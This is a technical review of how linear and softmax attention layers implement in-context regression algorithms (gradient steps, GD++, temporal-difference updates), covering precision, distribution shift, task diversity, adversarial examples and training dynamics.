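Successive layers reduce the condition number κ from 100 to 45, 20, 9.3, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07, 1.003 and 1.00001. The first few layers each cut κ by slightly more than half. Once κ = 1 + ε with ε small, the next layer reduces the excess ε to about ¾ε². When κ is close to 1, a single gradient step almost solves the problem.

With this γ, the input transformation is, up to a constant factor, the Newton–Schulz iteration, a second-order method for making a matrix orthogonal. The transformation multiplies each singular value σ of the input matrix (σ here is not the noise level) by 1 − γσ². If the largest singular value is 1, then γ = 1/3 and σ becomes σ(3 − σ²)/3, which is 2/3 of the Newton–Schulz update σ(3 − σ²)/2.

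The study's theoretical argument compares the highest power of M that each method can produce. After k steps, that power is about k for gradient descent and about 2ᵏ for Newton's method. For GD++ it is 3ᵏ after k layers, because each layer replaces M with (I − γM)M(I − γM), which is cubic in M.

Whether GD++ counts as gradient descent therefore depends on which inputs are used to describe it. Each layer takes an ordinary gradient step on the inputs it receives, but the stack is a second-order method in terms of the original inputs. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* acknowledges in a footnote that a variant of gradient descent can reach second-order rates, and counts this as support for its own claim. Convergence rates alone cannot distinguish the two descriptions. GD++ also does not explain every detail of the softmax result, since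 one GD++ layer is worth about 1.6 Newton iterations, not three, when measured by the highest power of M.

Trained linear stacks show the accelerating convergence. In the noiseless experiment of Vladymyrov and colleagues, the second through fifth GD++ layers reduced the loss by factors of 5, 18, 190 and 870. The sixth and seventh layers reduced it by smaller factors, perhaps because of limits in training or arithmetic.

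In linear layers, the weights can be inspected to identify the algorithm the model learned. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained stacks of linear layers to fill in the missing block of a low-rank matrix. Regression is the special case with a single missing entry. Removing seven of the eight heads hardly affected the error, and the remaining weight products were close to diagonal, with only q_x, p_x and p_y differing from zero. For a single missing entry, the resulting update rule is GD++. The extracted rule reproduced the tokens at every layer with a mean squared difference below 6 × 10⁻⁴. The step size for the labels was about 1.9 divided by the largest eigenvalue typical of the training data. Gradient descent stops converging when the numerator reaches 2.

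Linear attention can also carry out Newton's iteration directly. Giannou and colleagues construct two layers, with two heads each, that perform one iteration when the input contains the matrix to invert. For softmax attention, *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that K layers can carry out K approximate gradient steps in the limit of long contexts, and checks this on an eight-layer stack with weights set by hand.

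### Numerical precision

A numerical algorithm for least squares should keep improving until rounding error stops it, and should work on problems unlike those used to tune it. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* tests trained networks against these two standards and finds that softmax Transformers fail both. Adding layers helped less and less, and models with as many as 64 layers stalled at a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸, about a million times worse than gradient descent can reach at the same numerical precision. Making the regression targets ten times larger raised a 12-layer model's error by a factor of 10⁸, while a fixed number of gradient descent steps handled the larger targets well.

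Part of the problem is multiplication. The paper proves that a single-headed softmax attention layer cannot exactly square its inputs, and in its tests even eight-layer Transformers multiplied numbers imprecisely. Linear attention does not have this limitation because it consists of products and sums. Training was also difficult because random variation between batches of training problems eventually outweighed the gradient. Adjusting the learning rate to this variation and averaging successive updates removed much of this difficulty. A three-layer linear attention model then learned to output the gradient of a least-squares problem with an error of about 10⁻¹³.

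That model had an easier task than the networks in the regression experiments because it was trained to predict the gradients themselves. In the same paper, networks trained only to predict the final answer did not reach the same precision. However, the seven-layer linear stacks of Vladymyrov and colleagues, also trained only on the final answer, had already reached an error of about 10⁻¹² on noiseless standard Gaussian problems. The two experiments are only roughly comparable because they used different data and architectures, but the comparison suggests that linear attention can be very precise on the distribution it was trained on.

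The linear model was precise on problems like those it was trained on, but it generalised poorly. When it was used repeatedly to supply the gradient in a descent loop, it first reached a very small error, but its estimates eventually diverged. On regression targets outside the training range, it did almost as badly as the softmax Transformer. A gated convolutional network, also built from products and sums and trained in the same way, generalised far better.

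## Contexts that are time series or trajectories (2023 to 2026)

The theory so far assumes that a prompt contains independent examples, each already paired with its label. In text, however, each token depends on those before it, and the model has to predict the next one. Several papers therefore study what a linear layer computes when its context is a sequence of successive states. In the simplest cases, the layer again computes one gradient step.

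### Prediction as regression

An autoregressive process generates each state from earlier ones. The linear, first-order version is

x_(t+1) = W x_t + noise,

where every sequence has its own matrix W. Predicting x_(t+1) from x_1 to x_t is then a regression problem. Each pair of neighbours is a labelled example, with x_i as the input and x_(i+1) as the label, and the current state x_t is the query. Since the labels are now vectors, the label-input sum becomes a matrix,

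C_t = Σ x_(i+1) x_iᵀ, with i running from 1 to t − 1,

and one gradient step from zero predicts ηC_t x_t.

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) gives weights with which one linear layer makes this prediction. Token i consists of a blank slot for the prediction, the state x_i and the previous state x_(i−1).

1. The key of token i is x_(i−1) and the query vector of token t is x_t, so the score is x_(i−1)ᵀx_t.
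2. The value of token i is x_i.
3. The layer adds η Σ x_i (x_(i−1)ᵀx_t), which equals ηC_t x_t, to the blank slot of token t.

The state x_t is thus both the label of the newest pair and the input for the next prediction. A causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones, so the layer solves a separate regression at every position, using the same η each time.

Sharing one step size is a constraint. Suppose W rotates the plane by 90 degrees and the first state is (1, 0). After three states, C_3 equals W, so η = 1 gives a perfect prediction. After five states, C_5 equals 2W, and the same η predicts a state twice as long as the true one. Dividing by the number of pairs would solve this, but the layer in this construction only sums over the pairs.

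### How trained networks divide the work

Von Oswald and colleagues drew a new random orthogonal matrix W for every sequence and trained networks to predict the next state at all positions. They gave the purely linear networks inputs already in the form of three-part tokens. A single layer learned to perform one gradient step almost exactly. Its loss converged to that of the construction with tuned step size and starting weights, and its trained matrices had the predicted blocks.

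Stacking the construction does not give several ordinary gradient steps, because of the causal mask. After the first layer, the slot of token i contains a prediction based only on the states up to i. When a later token t uses that slot as a residual, the residual comes from weights fitted to less data than t has available. Von Oswald and colleagues expect the resulting algorithm to be slower than gradient descent. Their alternative leaves the labels alone and transforms the query instead. With M the sum of x_i x_iᵀ over the earlier states, successive layers approximate

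(M + I/λ)⁻¹ x_t

by an iterative method for linear equations. A single gradient step applied to the transformed query then gives the ridge regression prediction.

The evidence that trained stacks do this is mixed. In a six-layer linear network, the weight products consisted mostly of blocks proportional to the identity. Replacing each block by its mean left 16 numbers per head instead of 3,200, and the compressed network reached the same loss. Averaging its weights with the trained ones barely raised the loss, so the short parametrisation describes the network well. But the authors found the resulting formula hard to interpret and could not connect it exactly to their construction. They relied instead on probes and on matching losses. The probes recovered both the next state and the transformed query better at deeper layers. Six steps of the constructed method, tuned for accuracy and not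 to imitate the network, had nearly the same loss as the network at every sequence length. This is weaker evidence than the weight comparison for one layer.

Complete softmax Transformers received one state per token and had to form the pairs themselves. In a seven-layer model, the first layer attended to the current and previous tokens regardless of the data, and a linear probe on its output recovered the previous state almost perfectly. When the sequence showed only part of a hidden state, the probe recovered several earlier observations, which the network needs for such sequences. The researchers also replaced one attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the states had high enough dimension, this hardly affected the loss, except in the first layer. Copying seems to require the softmax, while the later layers operate in a nearly linear range.

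The most convincing evidence for the pairing mechanism is that trained models make the mistake it would cause. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the models ordinary regression prompts, in the order x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2. A network that pairs all neighbours will also treat y_1 as an input with label x_2, so it forms n − 1 false examples alongside the n real ones. As examples were added, the models' error rose briefly and then fell, but they still did worse than regression on the real examples alone. Least squares on the same mix of real and false pairs produced a similar curve, including the initial rise. Placing a single trained separator token between the examples improved the predictions considerably.

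### Orthogonal matrices and the format of the tokens

Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, worked out the best single layer for noiseless sequences. They split the computation into two steps. The layer first estimates W, or a power of it, from the context, and then multiplies one of the last states by that estimate. Their proofs assume that all the matrices W commute. A change of basis then makes every W diagonal, with complex entries λ_1 to λ_d of absolute value one.

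With three-part tokens, and with each block of the weights restricted to a multiple of the identity, the best layer takes one gradient step from zero. Its step size can be derived in a few lines. In each entry of the prediction, T context tokens contribute T copies of the right answer, along with (d − 1)T terms from the other entries, whose phases are random. The mean squared error of that entry is therefore

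(ηT − 1)² + η²(d − 1)T.

Training minimises the total over all lengths T from 2 to T_max, which gives

η = ΣT / Σ(T² + (d − 1)T).

For long sequences, η approaches 3/(2T_max). With d = 5 and T_max = 50, η is 0.027. The prediction then contains 27% of the right answer after 10 states and 133% after 50, so the shared step size is too small early in the sequence and too large at the end.

The formula changes completely when each token contains only one state. Sander and colleagues give this layer a learned positional encoding, a table of numbers that multiply the attention scores according to position. They also take the query vector from the second-to-last token, since otherwise the loss cannot reach zero. If the λ_j are independent, every perfect solution ignores all but the last two states. It obtains λ_j by multiplying the last state's j-th entry by the complex conjugate of the previous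 one, which requires at least d heads. If W is a real rotation, half as many heads are enough. In each plane of rotation, for states of length one, a perfect layer can compute

x_(T+1) = 2(x_Tᵀx_(T−1)) x_T − x_(T−1).

For a rotation by 60 degrees, the inner product is 1/2, so the next state is x_T − x_(T−1). This is a trigonometric identity and does not resemble gradient descent. It works because two noiseless states determine the angle. It would probably do badly with noisy states because it does no averaging.

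Without the commuting assumption, the results are experimental. Sander and colleagues trained stacks of one to six linear layers on three-part tokens. For the first few layers, the stacks were competitive with the same number of gradient descent steps, but beyond three layers gradient descent was better by orders of magnitude. With independent examples, by contrast, trained stacks outperformed plain gradient descent. The causal mask may partly explain the difference. A full Transformer with softmax and MLP layers did better than gradient descent.

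The same paper offers some evidence that text resembles such a process. The authors cut *Moby Dick* into sequences of five tokens, took the tokens' GPT-2 embeddings and fitted a matrix W to each sequence. Shuffling the book's tokens made sequences with a noticeable fitting error four times as common. The test is weak because the embeddings have 1,280 dimensions, and with that many, a matrix can nearly always fit four transitions between distinct vectors perfectly. The test therefore mostly counts sequences in which a repeated token has different successors.

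### Noisy observations of a hidden state

In many real series the state is hidden and the measurements are noisy. Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026), in *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, study systems of the form

h_(t+1) = F h_t + noise, y_t = gᵀh_t + noise,

where the layer sees only the numbers y_t. If F, g and the noise levels are known, the Kalman filter gives the best prediction. It is a linear function of past observations, and under standard conditions the influence of old ones fades exponentially. Regressing each y on a window of the k observations before it can therefore come close to the filter without knowing the system. Each token contains one such window and the observation that follows it.

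For k = 1, the best linear layer takes one gradient step from zero on this regression. The proof assumes that F and −F are equally likely. Changing the sign of F has the same effect as changing the sign of every second observation, which flips products of neighbouring observations but not squares. The right coefficient for y_(T−1) flips as well, so the squares are of no use in estimating it. The layer is left with the average r of the products y_i y_(i+1) and the prediction ηr y_(T−1), where

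η = E[y_T y_(T−1) r] / E[y_(T−1)² r²].

The step size η is an ordinary regression coefficient across training sequences, as is the best step for independent examples. In one experiment, with sequences of length 30 and a five-dimensional hidden state, the only nonzero entries of the trained matrices were −1.36 and −1.34, so η, their product, was about 1.8.

Vladarean and colleagues have no such theorem for longer windows, and there the trained layer does not take a plain gradient step. The off-diagonal blocks p and b, which vanish for independent examples, are now large. Multiplying out the weights they report for k = 2 suggests a reason. The coefficient that the layer gives to the older observation, y_(T−2), is roughly

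2.5·(mean square of y_i) + 4.6·(mean square of y_(i+2)) − 6.8·(mean of y_i y_(i+2)).

The two mean squares are nearly equal, so the coefficient is close to 7 times the difference between a mean square and the mean product of observations two steps apart. In this experiment F is diagonal and y is the sum of the five hidden entries plus noise, so the difference depends only on the noise levels. It is about 0.06 for almost any F, which makes the coefficient about 0.4 in most systems. A fixed positive coefficient is useful because observations two steps apart are positively correlated whatever the signs in F. The layer has no constant term and apparently builds one from the context.

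For the longer windows, Vladarean and colleagues instead compare the layer to two steps of the preconditioned conjugate gradient method, which combines successive gradients into better search directions. For k = 4, a direction in the trained predictor had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the corresponding conjugate-gradient direction in one experiment and 0.93 in another. However, they averaged the gradient and curvature over many systems before comparing the directions, so the result does not show that the directions agree within any particular context. They describe these tests as preliminary.

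### The same update in a recurrent network

Because linear attention can run as a recurrence, an ordinary recurrent network might learn the same algorithm. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with a network in which each unit multiplies its old value by its own fixed number λ and adds a new input. An input gate computes this new input as the product of two linear functions of the token. An output gate multiplies pairs of functions of the hidden units to produce the output. Such a network can reproduce a linear attention layer exactly. Units with λ = 1 accumulate products of keys and values, units with λ = 0 hold the current query vector, and the output gate multiplies the two.

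They first trained a network with 100 hidden units to imitate an attention layer. It needed only 14 of them, ten to store the symmetric state and four for the query vector.

They then trained networks directly on in-context regression, using N = 12 examples with inputs and labels of dimension d = 3. The loss was 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for one optimal gradient step. Because these networks are polynomials in the current token and the stored values, the researchers could also compare their coefficients with those of gradient descent. The three main coefficients were about 0.068, as gradient descent requires, and the rest were negligible. The theoretical value is 1/(N + d − 1/5), slightly different from the 1/(N + d + 1) for Gaussian inputs. Uniform inputs of variance one would account for the difference, since their fourth moment is 9/5 instead of 3.

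The algorithm is therefore not specific to attention. It seems to depend on multiplication, because replacing the gates with an MLP of the same size made the imitation much worse. Attention needs fewer parameters, about 3d² compared with on the order of d⁴ for the recurrent network. Not every recurrent network learns this update. An LSTM, an older gated design, could implement linear attention in principle, but it did not learn to do so in training. The GRU, a related design, cannot implement linear attention, yet it had the lowest regression error of the networks tested, well below that of one gradient step.

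### Correlated inputs

Dependence between examples matters even when the labels follow the usual regression rule. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, keep y = wᵀx + noise but let the inputs at positions a and b have correlation K_ab. If the query is independent of the context, N correlated examples are worth as much to a linear layer as

N_eff = N(1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ)

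independent ones. Here k₂ is the sum of all the K_ab² divided by N, and ρ is the variance of the label noise relative to that of the signal. Independent inputs have k₂ = 1, and any correlation increases it.

The derivation of the best single step gives the same result when pretraining data are unlimited. Correlation changes only the average of tr M², by multiplying its d + 1 term by k₂. Without noise, the best coefficient becomes a = 1/(N + (d + 1)k₂), and the error is exactly that of N/k₂ independent examples.

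For example, if the correlation falls off as exp(−|a − b|/5), 100 noiseless examples are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. With label noise at ρ = 1, 100 examples are equivalent to about 34, because the noise is still independent and averages out as before. The formula requires the correlations to be short compared with the context. If they extend over a fixed fraction of the context, adding examples no longer adds independent information at the same rate, and the theory can break down.

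Correlation between the query and the context, by contrast, lowers the error, modestly for linear attention and much more for softmax attention. Letey and colleagues suggest that softmax gains more because it can put most of its weight on the few most informative tokens, whereas the linear layer can use only sums over the whole context. If so, conclusions from linear layers on independent examples may understate what softmax attention can do with real sequences.

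### Temporal-difference updates

In reinforcement learning, the context can be a trajectory of states and rewards. One basic task is to estimate the value of each state, which is the expected sum of future rewards with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, for some γ below one. Let x_i now be a vector of features describing the i-th state, and let wᵀx_i be the estimate of its value. Temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate by means of the next one:

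w becomes w + α Σ (R_(i+1) + γwᵀx_(i+1) − wᵀx_i) x_i.

The bracket, called the temporal-difference error, compares the old estimate with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) showed that a stack of linear attention layers can run this algorithm, one update per layer. Context tokens have the form (x_i, γx_(i+1), R_(i+1)), and the query token is (x_q, 0, 0). With α = 1, the first layer works as follows.

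1. The score between context tokens i and j is x_iᵀ(γx_(j+1) − x_j).
2. The value of token i is its reward. Adding up values times scores changes the reward slot of token j to R_(j+1) + γw_1ᵀx_(j+1) − w_1ᵀx_j, where w_1 = Σ R_(i+1)x_i.
3. The query's slot becomes −w_1ᵀx_q, and the read-out reverses the sign.

The reward slots now hold the temporal-difference errors of w_1, so the next layer can make the next update in the same way. Likewise, the label slots in the regression construction hold residuals. The only difference here is the extra γx_(j+1) in the score.

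In a simple example, two states alternate, with γ = 1/2. Leaving state 1 gives no reward, and leaving state 2 gives a reward of 1. The states have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each transition appears once in the context.

| | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 0 | 1 |
| After two layers | 0.5 | 1 |
| After three layers | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| True value | 0.67 | 1.33 |

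After one layer, the estimates are the immediate rewards. Since w_1 does not contain γ, a single layer of this kind makes the same predictions whether it implements temporal-difference learning or a gradient step on a regression that predicts rewards. Telling the two apart requires at least two layers, or repeated use of one.

Training could produce such weights because they are a global minimum of several pretraining losses, as Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) prove in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They also prove that the predictions converge to the true values as the number of layers grows, if the prompt lists every state along with its expected successor. Xie and colleagues need only a single observed trajectory. Their prompt stores w in a separate token, and one layer computes the updated w. Because successive states in a trajectory are dependent, n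 transitions are equivalent to fewer than n independent ones, but the reduction factor grows only logarithmically with n.

Being a global minimum is a weak property here because the loss in Xie and colleagues' theorem cannot be negative and approaches zero for any weights whose repeated updates settle at the temporal-difference solution. The theorem covers a range of step sizes, so training could end at many different minima. The experiments are more informative about what training finds. When every entry of P and Q was free to change, the blocks that the construction requires grew during training and the other entries stayed small, on average over ten runs.

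## What the learned matrix keeps of its training data (2023 to 2026)

The layer estimates the rule by multiplying the label-input sum s by a matrix A. For Gaussian data, A equals Γ⁻¹, which depends on the covariance of the training inputs, the length of the training contexts and the label noise. When a prompt differs from the training prompts in one of these, the layer still applies the matrix it learned in training, and the formula gives the size of the resulting error.

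### Changed inputs

Suppose that the inputs vary independently along the same axes in training and testing, that w is standard Gaussian and that the labels are noiseless. Let γ_i be the i-th diagonal entry of Γ, t_i the variance of the i-th entry of the test inputs, T the sum of the t_i, and m the number of test examples. The same averages that led to Γ then give the error

Σ t_i [ (1 − t_i/γ_i)² + t_i(t_i + T)/(mγ_i²) ].

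On average, the layer recovers a fraction t_i/γ_i of the true weight, so the first term is a systematic error. The second term comes from random variation in a finite context and goes to zero as m grows.

The two-dimensional layer in the earlier example had training variances of 4 and 1, with N = 20, so the entries of Γ were 4.45 and 1.3.

| Variances of the test inputs | Error, m = 20 | Error, unlimited context | Error of always predicting zero |
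|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1, as in training | 0.64 | 0.09 | 5 |
| 1 and 4 | 22.1 | 17.9 | 5 |
| 16 and 4 (inputs doubled) | 160 | 125 | 20 |
| 1 and 0.25 (inputs halved) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1.25 |

Least squares makes no error in any of these rows. With the two variances swapped, the layer estimates the first weight at 22% of its true value and the second at 308%, and does far worse than a model that ignores the prompt. A longer context hardly helps, because s/m only converges to a value that A converts wrongly. Inputs smaller than those in training make the predictions too small, which gives an error at most about as large as predicting zero would, but the error from larger inputs has no upper limit.

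Zhang and colleagues call this a covariate shift, and show that multiplying all inputs by c multiplies the predicted rule by about c² when contexts are long. They contrast it with changes in the rule and noise in the labels, both of which the layer tolerates. The estimate is linear in w, so a long context recovers a rule of any length or direction, and independent label noise averages out. The stored noise level also matters little. With N = 20 and d = 10, a layer trained on clean labels has an error of 5.6 on test labels with noise of variance 10, compared with 5.1 for a layer trained for that noise.

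The layer also predicts well on queries from a different distribution, provided that the context inputs still resemble the training inputs. In effect, it fits weights to the context before using the query, and if those weights are nearly right, they work for any query. With a short context, they may be right only in some directions. For example, if A is a multiple of the identity and the query is orthogonal to every context input, the prediction is zero. Garg and colleagues had observed the same in their softmax Transformers.

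### Changed context length

Training on short contexts leaves the error floor described earlier, but training on long contexts and testing on short ones can be worse. With standard Gaussian inputs and d = 10, a layer trained on contexts of 200 examples learns a matrix that hardly shrinks s, because 200 examples give a reliable s. On a context of five examples, this layer's error is 19.8, compared with 10 for always predicting zero and 6.9 for a layer trained on contexts of five.

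Wu and colleagues compare the layer with optimally tuned ridge regression in this situation, assuming the noise is at least about as strong as the signal. The layer's error relative to ridge regression depends on how quickly the input variances fall from one direction to the next. If the i-th variance is proportional to i⁻ᵃ, with a above 1, the layer's error is about (N/m)^(1/a) times that of ridge regression. For a = 2 and training contexts four times as long as the test context, the error doubles, up to constants the theorem doesn't specify. If each variance is half the one before, the factor is only log N/log m.

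### Training on many covariances

An obvious remedy is to vary the input covariance during training. Zhang and colleagues analysed prompts that each have their own random diagonal covariance matrix, and proved that training still reaches a global minimum from suitable starting weights. The trouble is that the layer has just one A for all of them. For long contexts, the entry of A for a direction approaches

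E[λ²]/E[λ³],

where λ is the random variance in that direction. If λ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the two averages are 2 and 6, so the entry is 1/3. The layer then multiplies each true weight by λ/3, which is correct only where the variance happens to be 3. Averaged over covariances, its prediction is a third of the right answer.

A similar calculation gives an error of E[λ(1 − λ/3)²] = 1/3 of the label variance, even with unlimited contexts. Inverting the average covariance would instead give A = I and an error of three times the label variance, mostly because of the directions with unusually large variance. The trained matrix is therefore a sensible compromise, but no single matrix can do well here.

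Zhang and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style models on 20-dimensional inputs, some with a fixed covariance and some with random ones. The fixed-covariance models also handled random covariances when the variances were not too large, but failed when the test variances were four or nine times those of the random training distribution. Training on random covariances helped, though at nine times the variance the models still did worse than least squares. The larger models therefore adapt to the inputs in the prompt, within limits. Unlike the linear layer, they had a jump in error once the test context was longer than any in training, which Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute to position codes that training had never adjusted.

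### A limited number of prompts

The formula for Γ assumes unlimited training data. With a finite training set, A also fits random features of the particular prompts. Lu and colleagues worked out how much data is enough. Their training set has n prompts, and each prompt uses a rule from a fixed list of k rules. When p = 0, training is the ridge regression mentioned earlier, with d(d + 1) unknown weights.

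They let all the quantities grow together, keeping N/d, k/d and n/d² constant. They chose these ratios because estimating one rule takes on the order of d examples, learning how the rules are distributed takes on the order of d rules, and fitting about d² weights takes on the order of d² prompts. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations at d = 100 agree closely with the resulting curves.

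If every prompt has a new rule and n exceeds d², their formula without a ridge penalty contains the same factor that applied to nonlinear labels:

error = (label noise + error of the best single step) · n/(n − d²).

With N = 20, d = 10 and clean labels, the best step leaves 35% of the label variance unexplained. By this formula, which is only approximate at such a small d, a layer fitted to 200 prompts leaves 71%, and one fitted to 1,000 leaves 39%. Wu and colleagues reach a compatible result for a layer trained by stochastic gradient descent on one new task per step. In the worst case, the excess error after n tasks is about d²/n, apart from logarithmic factors. It can be much smaller when a few directions carry most of the input variance, because the layer then needs to learn only a few entries of A accurately. If the variance halves from each direction to the next, their bound does not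 depend on d.

Below d² prompts, the error does not simply fall as data are added. For very long contexts, new rules in every prompt and label noise equal to 1% of the signal, Lu and colleagues' formula gives these values:

| Training prompts, as a multiple of d² | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, relative to the signal | 0.52 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Statisticians call this shape double descent. Near n = d², the layer has just enough weights to fit every training label, including the noise, but only by making those weights very large. With more prompts, an exact fit becomes impossible and the noise averages out. With fewer, many exact fits exist and the method picks the one with the smallest weights. A ridge penalty flattens the peak.

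Lu and colleagues found the same peak in linear attention with unconstrained weights and in softmax Transformers of up to three blocks. The number of prompts at the peak grew roughly as the square of d, with fitted exponents between 1.66 and 2.13. They doubt that the peak matters for language models, which are trained on most of their text only once.

### A limited number of tasks

Repeating the same few rules has a different effect from repeating prompts. Let R be the average of w wᵀ over the k training rules. Regressing w on s, as before, now gives a matrix A that is roughly proportional to

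R(R + qI)⁻¹, with q = (1 + ρ)d/N,

where ρ is the noise variance relative to the signal. If k is smaller than d, the training rules leave some directions out. R is zero there, and A deletes those components from s.

For example, suppose every training rule in two dimensions is a multiple of (1, 0). On long contexts with standard Gaussian inputs, A is then close to [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. Given the rule w = (2, −1) from the running example, the layer estimates (2, 0), and the second weight stays at zero however many examples the context has. For the query (1, −1), the layer therefore predicts 2 instead of 3.

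Lu and colleagues detect this kind of memorising by subtracting the error on training rules from the error on new rules. With long contexts, ample prompts and no label noise, the difference is a fraction 1 − k/d of the label variance when k is below d, and zero otherwise. In shorter contexts the difference shrinks gradually, like d/k, because of the variation in R. With d = 10 and 128 random rules, the eigenvalues of R range from about 0.5 to 1.6, so A still weights some directions more than others. With 2,000 rules they range from 0.86 to 1.15, which probably partly explains why von Oswald and colleagues' layers matched gradient descent only after training on about 2,000 tasks. *Linear Self-Attention for Regression*, a blog post that reimplements the reduced layer with d = 8, also reports that A is nearly a multiple of the identity and b is nearly zero once there are many tasks.

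A longer context can even increase the error on new rules. If k is below d and the fit has no penalty, this error grows without limit as N increases. Long contexts leave almost no variation in s outside the span of the training rules, so the fit can assign huge coefficients to those directions without raising the training error. Those coefficients then cause large errors on new rules.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* follows the training of a finite-size layer with a small penalty, where each prompt has its own rule. With d = 10, N = 100 and ten prompts, the training error fell almost to zero while the test error rose. With 100 prompts, both errors fell.

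### Models that can memorise whole tasks

The linear layer memorises only in a weak sense. The matrix A stores the second moments of the training rules, and b can at most add a fixed direction, so the layer cannot pick one rule out of a list. A larger model might be able to, and Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They used an eight-layer GPT-2-style Transformer with eight-dimensional inputs, up to 16 examples and noisy labels.

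For a finite list of training rules, the best predictor is a weighted average of the listed rules. Each rule's weight is proportional to exp(−E/(2σ²)), where E is the sum of its squared errors on the context. After a few examples, one rule usually has almost all the weight. This predictor is excellent on the listed rules and poor on others. For new Gaussian rules, the best predictor is ridge regression.

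With up to about 64 training rules, the Transformer behaved like the weighted average and failed on new rules. With more, it moved towards ridge regression. Increasing the number of training sequences per rule favoured memorising, as expected, up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules. Beyond that threshold, more sequences brought the model closer to ridge regression, although the weighted average would have had a lower training loss. The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the dimension d, from about 2¹⁴ rules at d = 8 to 2¹⁶ at d = 32. By contrast, Lu and colleagues argue that the number of training rules the weighted average needs to do well on new ones grows exponentially with d.

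The linear layer makes its transition near k = d, which would be eight rules, compared with more than 16,000 for the Transformer. The simpler model generalises from fewer tasks because it lacks the capacity to do anything else. Other results of Raventós and colleagues fit this explanation. A smaller Transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² rules, and weight decay also lowered the threshold, though it reduced accuracy somewhat. The comparison between the linear layer and the Transformer is loose, however, because the two studies locate their transitions by different measures. Limited capacity also does not explain everything about the Transformer, which did better on new rules than a blurred version of the weighted average that Raventós and colleagues had built to imitate imperfect memory and tuned for new rules.

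### Altered examples

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that replacing any one example in the prompt can make the trained linear layer predict any chosen number. Either the new input or the new label can look ordinary, as long as the other can be chosen freely.

In the running example, the layer with step size 1/2 predicts (y_1 − y_2)/6, which is 0.5. An attacker can make it predict 100 by changing the first label from 2 to 599, or by keeping that label and changing the first input from (1, 0) to (299.5, 0). Changing only the third example's label has no effect, because its input is orthogonal to the query, but with Gaussian inputs such orthogonality has probability zero. A longer context offers limited protection, since the required change grows only in proportion to N.

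Least squares has the same weakness as gradient descent because it is also linear in the labels. On the same prompt it predicts y_1 − y_2, so a first label of 99 is enough for the attack. Retraining the linear layer on altered prompts could not fix the problem either, because A = 0 is the only matrix in the form sᵀA x_q / N that resists every such attack.

Nonlinear models have more capacity to resist altered examples, but they do not do so by default. Anwar and colleagues attacked GPT-2-style models trained on 40 examples in 20 dimensions, using gradients to search for harmful alterations. Changing one input was usually enough to bring an eight-layer model close to the attacker's chosen output, while attacks on labels generally had to change several. Adding layers did not consistently improve robustness. Longer contexts helped against a fixed number of altered examples but not against a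 fixed proportion.

Training on attacked prompts did help. A model trained against three altered examples at a time also resisted seven, and a relatively short round of extra training worked about as well as training from scratch. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly when the training used altered inputs and moderately when it used altered labels. It is unknown how the robust models resist the attacks. One way would be to ignore outliers, but the linear layer cannot do that because it adds up all the examples before any could be rejected.

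Anwar and colleagues also used the attacks to compare algorithms. Prompt alterations computed from the linear formula moved the outputs of trained linear layers to the chosen value. The same alterations disrupted the outputs of GPT-2-style models but did not move them to that value, so those models were not taking a single gradient step on such prompts. Attacks transferred well between small Transformers trained from different random seeds, but poorly between large ones. Models that are equally accurate on ordinary prompts may therefore compute different things on unusual ones.

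### What the layer learns from the prompt

The layer can still learn in context when its weights store part of the answer. Ridge regression also has to be given a noise level, and a good statistician uses prior knowledge too. If the training rules are varied enough, the weights contain nothing about the particular w behind a new prompt, so the layer learns in the sense that it has to get w from the labels.

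The learned matrix stores the scale and spread of the training inputs, which is odd because both, unlike the noise level, are easy to estimate from a few examples. The layer's state contains the matrix M, from which the scale and spread could be computed, but with p at zero M has no effect on the prediction. The layer therefore uses the values stored during training.

Zhang and colleagues' definition of in-context learning allows for this, because it requires a model to learn a class of functions only for a stated distribution of inputs, and only up to an error that longer prompts need not remove. By this definition, the trained layer does learn linear regression for the input distribution it was trained on. Stacked GD++ layers use M from the current prompt, but they apply it with a coefficient γ fixed during training, so a large enough change of scale makes them fail too.

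## How training reaches these weights (2023 to 2026)

The theorems of 2023 identify the weights with the lowest loss, but training could stop elsewhere, because gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero. For example, the linear layer's prediction is c sᵀA x_q / N, so if c and A are both zero, the layer uselessly predicts zero for every input. The gradient is also zero there, because changing either c or A alone leaves the prediction at zero.

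Theorists usually study training through gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The weights θ then move continuously, following

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

Here L is half the average squared error over an unlimited supply of prompts, so training has no sampling noise. The loss never rises, and the learning rate only sets the unit of time.

### Convergence from balanced starting weights

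Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow reaches the global minimum for Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, provided that the blocks p and b start at zero, c starts at a small positive value c₀, and A starts at c₀ times a positive semidefinite matrix whose squared entries add up to one. The value c₀ is small enough if c₀²√d times the largest eigenvalue of Γ is less than 2. For standard Gaussian inputs with N = 20 and d = 10, c₀ has to be below 0.64.

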